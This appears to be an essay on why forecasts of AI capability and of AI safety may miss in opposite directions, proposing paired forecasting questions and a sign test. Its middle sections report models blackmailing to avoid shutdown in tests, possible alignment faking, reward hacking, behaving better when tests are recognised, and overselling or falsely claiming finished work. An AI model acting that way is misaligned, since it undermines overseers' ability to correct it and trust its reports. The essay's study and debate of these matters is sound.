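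Narrow intervals make misses look more shocking, but they don't explain why the misses fall in one direction. Meng and colleagues found that energy experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than statistical models produced. Steinhardt found that ranges in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also seemed too narrow. AI experts' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score should have had a 5% chance of being too low, but a better-informed crowd a year later put the chance at about 15%, and at about 25% for the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

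A 2021 pilot study tested a new elicitation method in which technical specialists and experts on policy and adoption take turns revising the forecast. Forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who had no help. The method seems a good fit for AI, where many of the surprises have been about money, but it would not correct a median that is too low.

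### Expecting too much safety

A safety score can drop after publication, when someone finds a better attack, so a forecast can look accurate when a question closes and too optimistic a year later. In the contest, even the direction of the robustness error depends on which score is used. One 2021 defence at first scored slightly above the forecast, but a better attack later cut its score by seven points, leaving it below the forecast. Forecasters who know this history can allow for such drops, so the error should be largest among people who take published scores at face value.

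People who work on a method, or pay for it, may also expect too much of it. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasting, describes an analysis of German and Austrian technology surveys from the 1990s, in which experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves slightly lower. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that its approach was "pretty likely going to work", but OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

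Yet Leike later made the opposite mistake. In early 2025, Leike wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about how deceptive the newest models were becoming, and has since said that it "didn't age well". Enthusiasm for one's own work should also make capability researchers too optimistic about capability, contrary to the hypothesis.

If error has a floor below which it can't fall, a forecaster who overlooks it would miss by more at longer horizons. Suppose a classifier has 25% robust error, of which 10 points are irreducible, and the rest falls 11% a year. Total error will be 23.4% after one year and 18.4% after five. A forecaster who applies the same 11% to the whole error will predict 22.3% and 14.0%. The miss is only about one point in the first year, so a floor can't explain much of the contest's one-year error.

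Forecasters sometimes ignore such limits. Epoch AI notes that the maximum possible score on RE-Bench is about 1.82, and that some survey respondents predicted higher scores. Energy modellers made the opposite mistake by assuming floors under solar prices that turned out not to exist.

Finally, readers may treat a target, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's for 2027, as a prediction. Averaging such targets with real forecasts will give a date that is too early, even if every researcher involved privately expected a later one.

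The table compares what the causes predict. "Too low" means that forecasters expected too little progress.

| Cause | Capability forecasts | Safety forecasts | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged investment | Too low if spending jumps | Too high if funding disappoints | Ask for forecasts at several levels of spending |
| Poor intuition about compounding | Too low | Either | Ask some forecasters for doubling times instead |
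| Anchoring on today's score | Too low | Too low | Hide the score from half the forecasters |
| Narrow intervals | Either | Either | Count the results that fall outside the ranges |
| Later attacks | Little effect | Too high | Score the question again a year later |
| Enthusiasm for one's own field | Too high | Too high | Compare insiders with outsiders |
| Overlooked floors or ceilings | Too high near the ceiling | Too high near the floor | See whether errors grow with the horizon |

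Two of these causes could each explain both errors. Misjudged investment could explain them if capability research received more money than expected and safety research received less. Straight-line thinking could explain them if forecasters underestimated how fast capability compounds and expected failure rates to keep falling by the same number of percentage points each year. Otherwise, the hypothesis requires a different cause for each error, such as anchoring for capability forecasts and later attacks for safety forecasts.

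### Safety results that may have beaten expectations

The contest included one safety question, which was about image classifiers. Many people working on language models think that safety has gone better than they feared. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that, by several measures, models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. Barak had seen a risk that alignment would stall once people could no longer supervise models reliably, but it kept improving. Barak connects this improvement to the absence of significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models.

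The graphs are fake in that they show Barak's intuitions rather than data. Barak also thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and considers adversarial robustness, dishonesty and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) unsolved. These views are consistent, because safety can progress faster than forecasters expected and still be too slow.

Leike (2026) gives more specific evidence in *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that it "increasingly looks solvable". In Anthropic's tests, one AI agent puts a model in difficult situations, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's May models, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models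 also improved. In tests of whether models would harm people for their own goals, such as by blackmailing someone to avoid shutdown, misbehaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 after fairly simple changes to training.

Other researchers came to see the risk as lower. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because current methods seemed likely to be enough. Greenblatt says basic oversight methods have worked better than expected despite the lack of effort.

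These are counterexamples to the idea that experts always expect too much from safety, but they are of little use for scoring forecasts. Nobody appears to have published a dated forecast of the audit scores before they improved, and Leike's memo was internal. Anthropic also uses the audit to guide training. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, welcomes the improvement and quotes Leike as calling the audit the first alignment metric researchers could "hill-climb on". Optimising for a test tends to make it less informative, and models that recognise a test can behave better during it. Leike says Anthropic examined the models' internals for signs of such recognition and found that it played a fairly minor part.

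Critics reply that the gains leave the hard part of the problem unsolved. Companies train away the misbehaviour they can see, so a model would come to look aligned whether or not it was. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that current models are "pretty well aligned" but argues that researchers have met only the easy version of the problem, in which people can still read and check a model's work. The misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to recognise, partly because models often state their bad intentions in their reasoning.

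Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. That would reward gathering money and influence, and could produce a model that pretends to be aligned to keep its goals. In early 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and thinks companies have not yet done enough of this training to find out. After a fair test of a different danger, that training on text alone would produce a misaligned agent, Hubinger lowered the estimate from 5–10% to 1–5%.

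Greenblatt doubts that even current models are well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. An AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" replied on the forum LessWrong, objecting to the piece's mood but not disputing its particular claims.

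Leike accepts much of this. He writes that alignment is still "on easy mode" and that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite working on them for much of the year. He expects AI systems that do research to help with the remaining work, and thinks such systems are now in sight. Barak also expects AI to help, but warns that it won't be a "magic bullet". The disagreement is mostly about what will happen when people can no longer check the work, and the 2025 audit scores can't settle that.

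### Twenty pairs of questions

A direct test would ask the same people about capability and safety at the same time, with the same deadline. The organisers could start with pairs like these:

| Capability question | Safety question |
|---|---|
| How long a software task can the best agent complete half the time? | How many hours will an expert need to find a universal jailbreak? |
| What share of a secret set of cyber tasks will the best model solve? | What share of planted flaws will the best auditing method find in a secret set of models? |
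| What will the best model score on a new set of maths problems? | How often will a fixed weak judge accept wrong solutions after a debate? |

The organisers should set the tests, the attackers' budget and the graders in advance, and run all the tests themselves. Epoch AI found that some respondents gave low forecasts for a cybersecurity benchmark because they expected companies not to report high scores, so they were forecasting what companies would publish rather than how much AI would improve. The oversight questions should also specify the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system. Otherwise safety might beat its forecast only because systems much more capable than their supervisors hadn't arrived yet.

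Each forecasting question should state how much effort it assumes. Forecasters could give one answer for 600 full-time safety researchers, another for 1,200 and another for 2,400, and the organisers would later score the answer whose assumed number was closest to the actual one. Capability questions would vary the assumed spending in the same way. If the errors disappear, forecasters understood the research but misjudged the budgets.

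To score a pair, the organisers find where each result falls in its forecast distribution, with higher percentiles always meaning more progress. If capability came in at the 80th percentile and safety at the 35th, the pair counts as a plus. If safety came in higher, it is a minus. When errors are random, pluses and minuses are equally likely, so the chance of 15 or more pluses in 20 independent pairs is

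(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 2.1%

The numerator is the number of ways to get 15 to 20 pluses. This is called a sign test, and it ignores the size of the errors, so one huge miss like the MATH result can't dominate.

A single plus would occur by chance half the time. Compared with chance, a theory that 75% of pairs will be pluses gains little from one plus, which raises its odds by a factor of only 1.5, while 15 pluses and 5 minuses raise them by a factor of about 14. Even 20 pairs would usually miss a mild bias. They would include at least 15 pluses about 62% of the time if the true rate is 75%, but only 13% of the time if it is 60%.

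Pluses mean that capability did better relative to its forecasts than safety did relative to its own, but both might have beaten their forecasts. To confirm that the errors go in opposite directions, the organisers would also count how often capability landed above its median forecast and how often safety landed below its own.

The pairs must be reasonably independent, because one powerful new model could settle several of them at once. If the 20 pairs came in five groups of four, and the pairs in each group always had the same result, the chance of 15 or more pluses would rise from 2% to 19%. Spreading the questions over different methods and dates would help. Five new pairs every six months, each with a one-year horizon, would give 20 results in two and a half years. The organisers should then attack the safety methods again a year later to see how many scores had dropped.

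### Correcting a forecast only once

A planner could use the results to adjust a new forecast. For a failure rate, let r be the actual fall in its logarithm divided by the forecast fall. An r of 1 means the forecast was right, and 0.75 means that safety made three-quarters of the expected progress. The planner shouldn't apply the average past value, r̄, in full, because a short record could be mostly luck. A more cautious multiplier is

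1 + w(r̄ − 1), with w = s₀² / (s₀² + s²/n)

Here n is the number of past questions, s is how much r varies from question to question, and s₀ is how large a lasting bias seems plausible before looking at the record. With guesses of 0.5 for s and 0.25 for s₀, the weight w is 0.2 after one question and 0.83 after twenty.

The robustness record didn't improve during the contest's first year, so r was zero. With a weight of 0.2 on r, the multiplier for safety forecasts is 0.8. A planner who gave r full weight would multiply every safety forecast by zero and predict no further progress.

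The other danger is correcting an error that forecasters have already corrected. Suppose a panel privately expects a safeguard's failure rate to fall from 10% to 4%, and its long forecasting record supports a multiplier of 0.75. The corrected forecast is 10% × 0.4^0.75, or about 5%. But if the panel knows its record, it may make this adjustment itself and report 5%. A planner who applies the multiplier again will get about 6%.

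Forecasters do learn from past misses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a participant cited Steinhardt's first results "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". But Steinhardt's own 2022 forecast for MATH turned out slightly too high, so raising it to allow for the previous year's miss would have made it worse.

The planner can avoid this by asking forecasters for one forecast before they see their past errors and another after. The planner should then use past errors in each kind of forecast to correct only new forecasts of that kind. If the new forecast already includes a measured floor, or uses scores that have held up through a year of attacks, the planner should recalculate the past errors with the same adjustment before using them.
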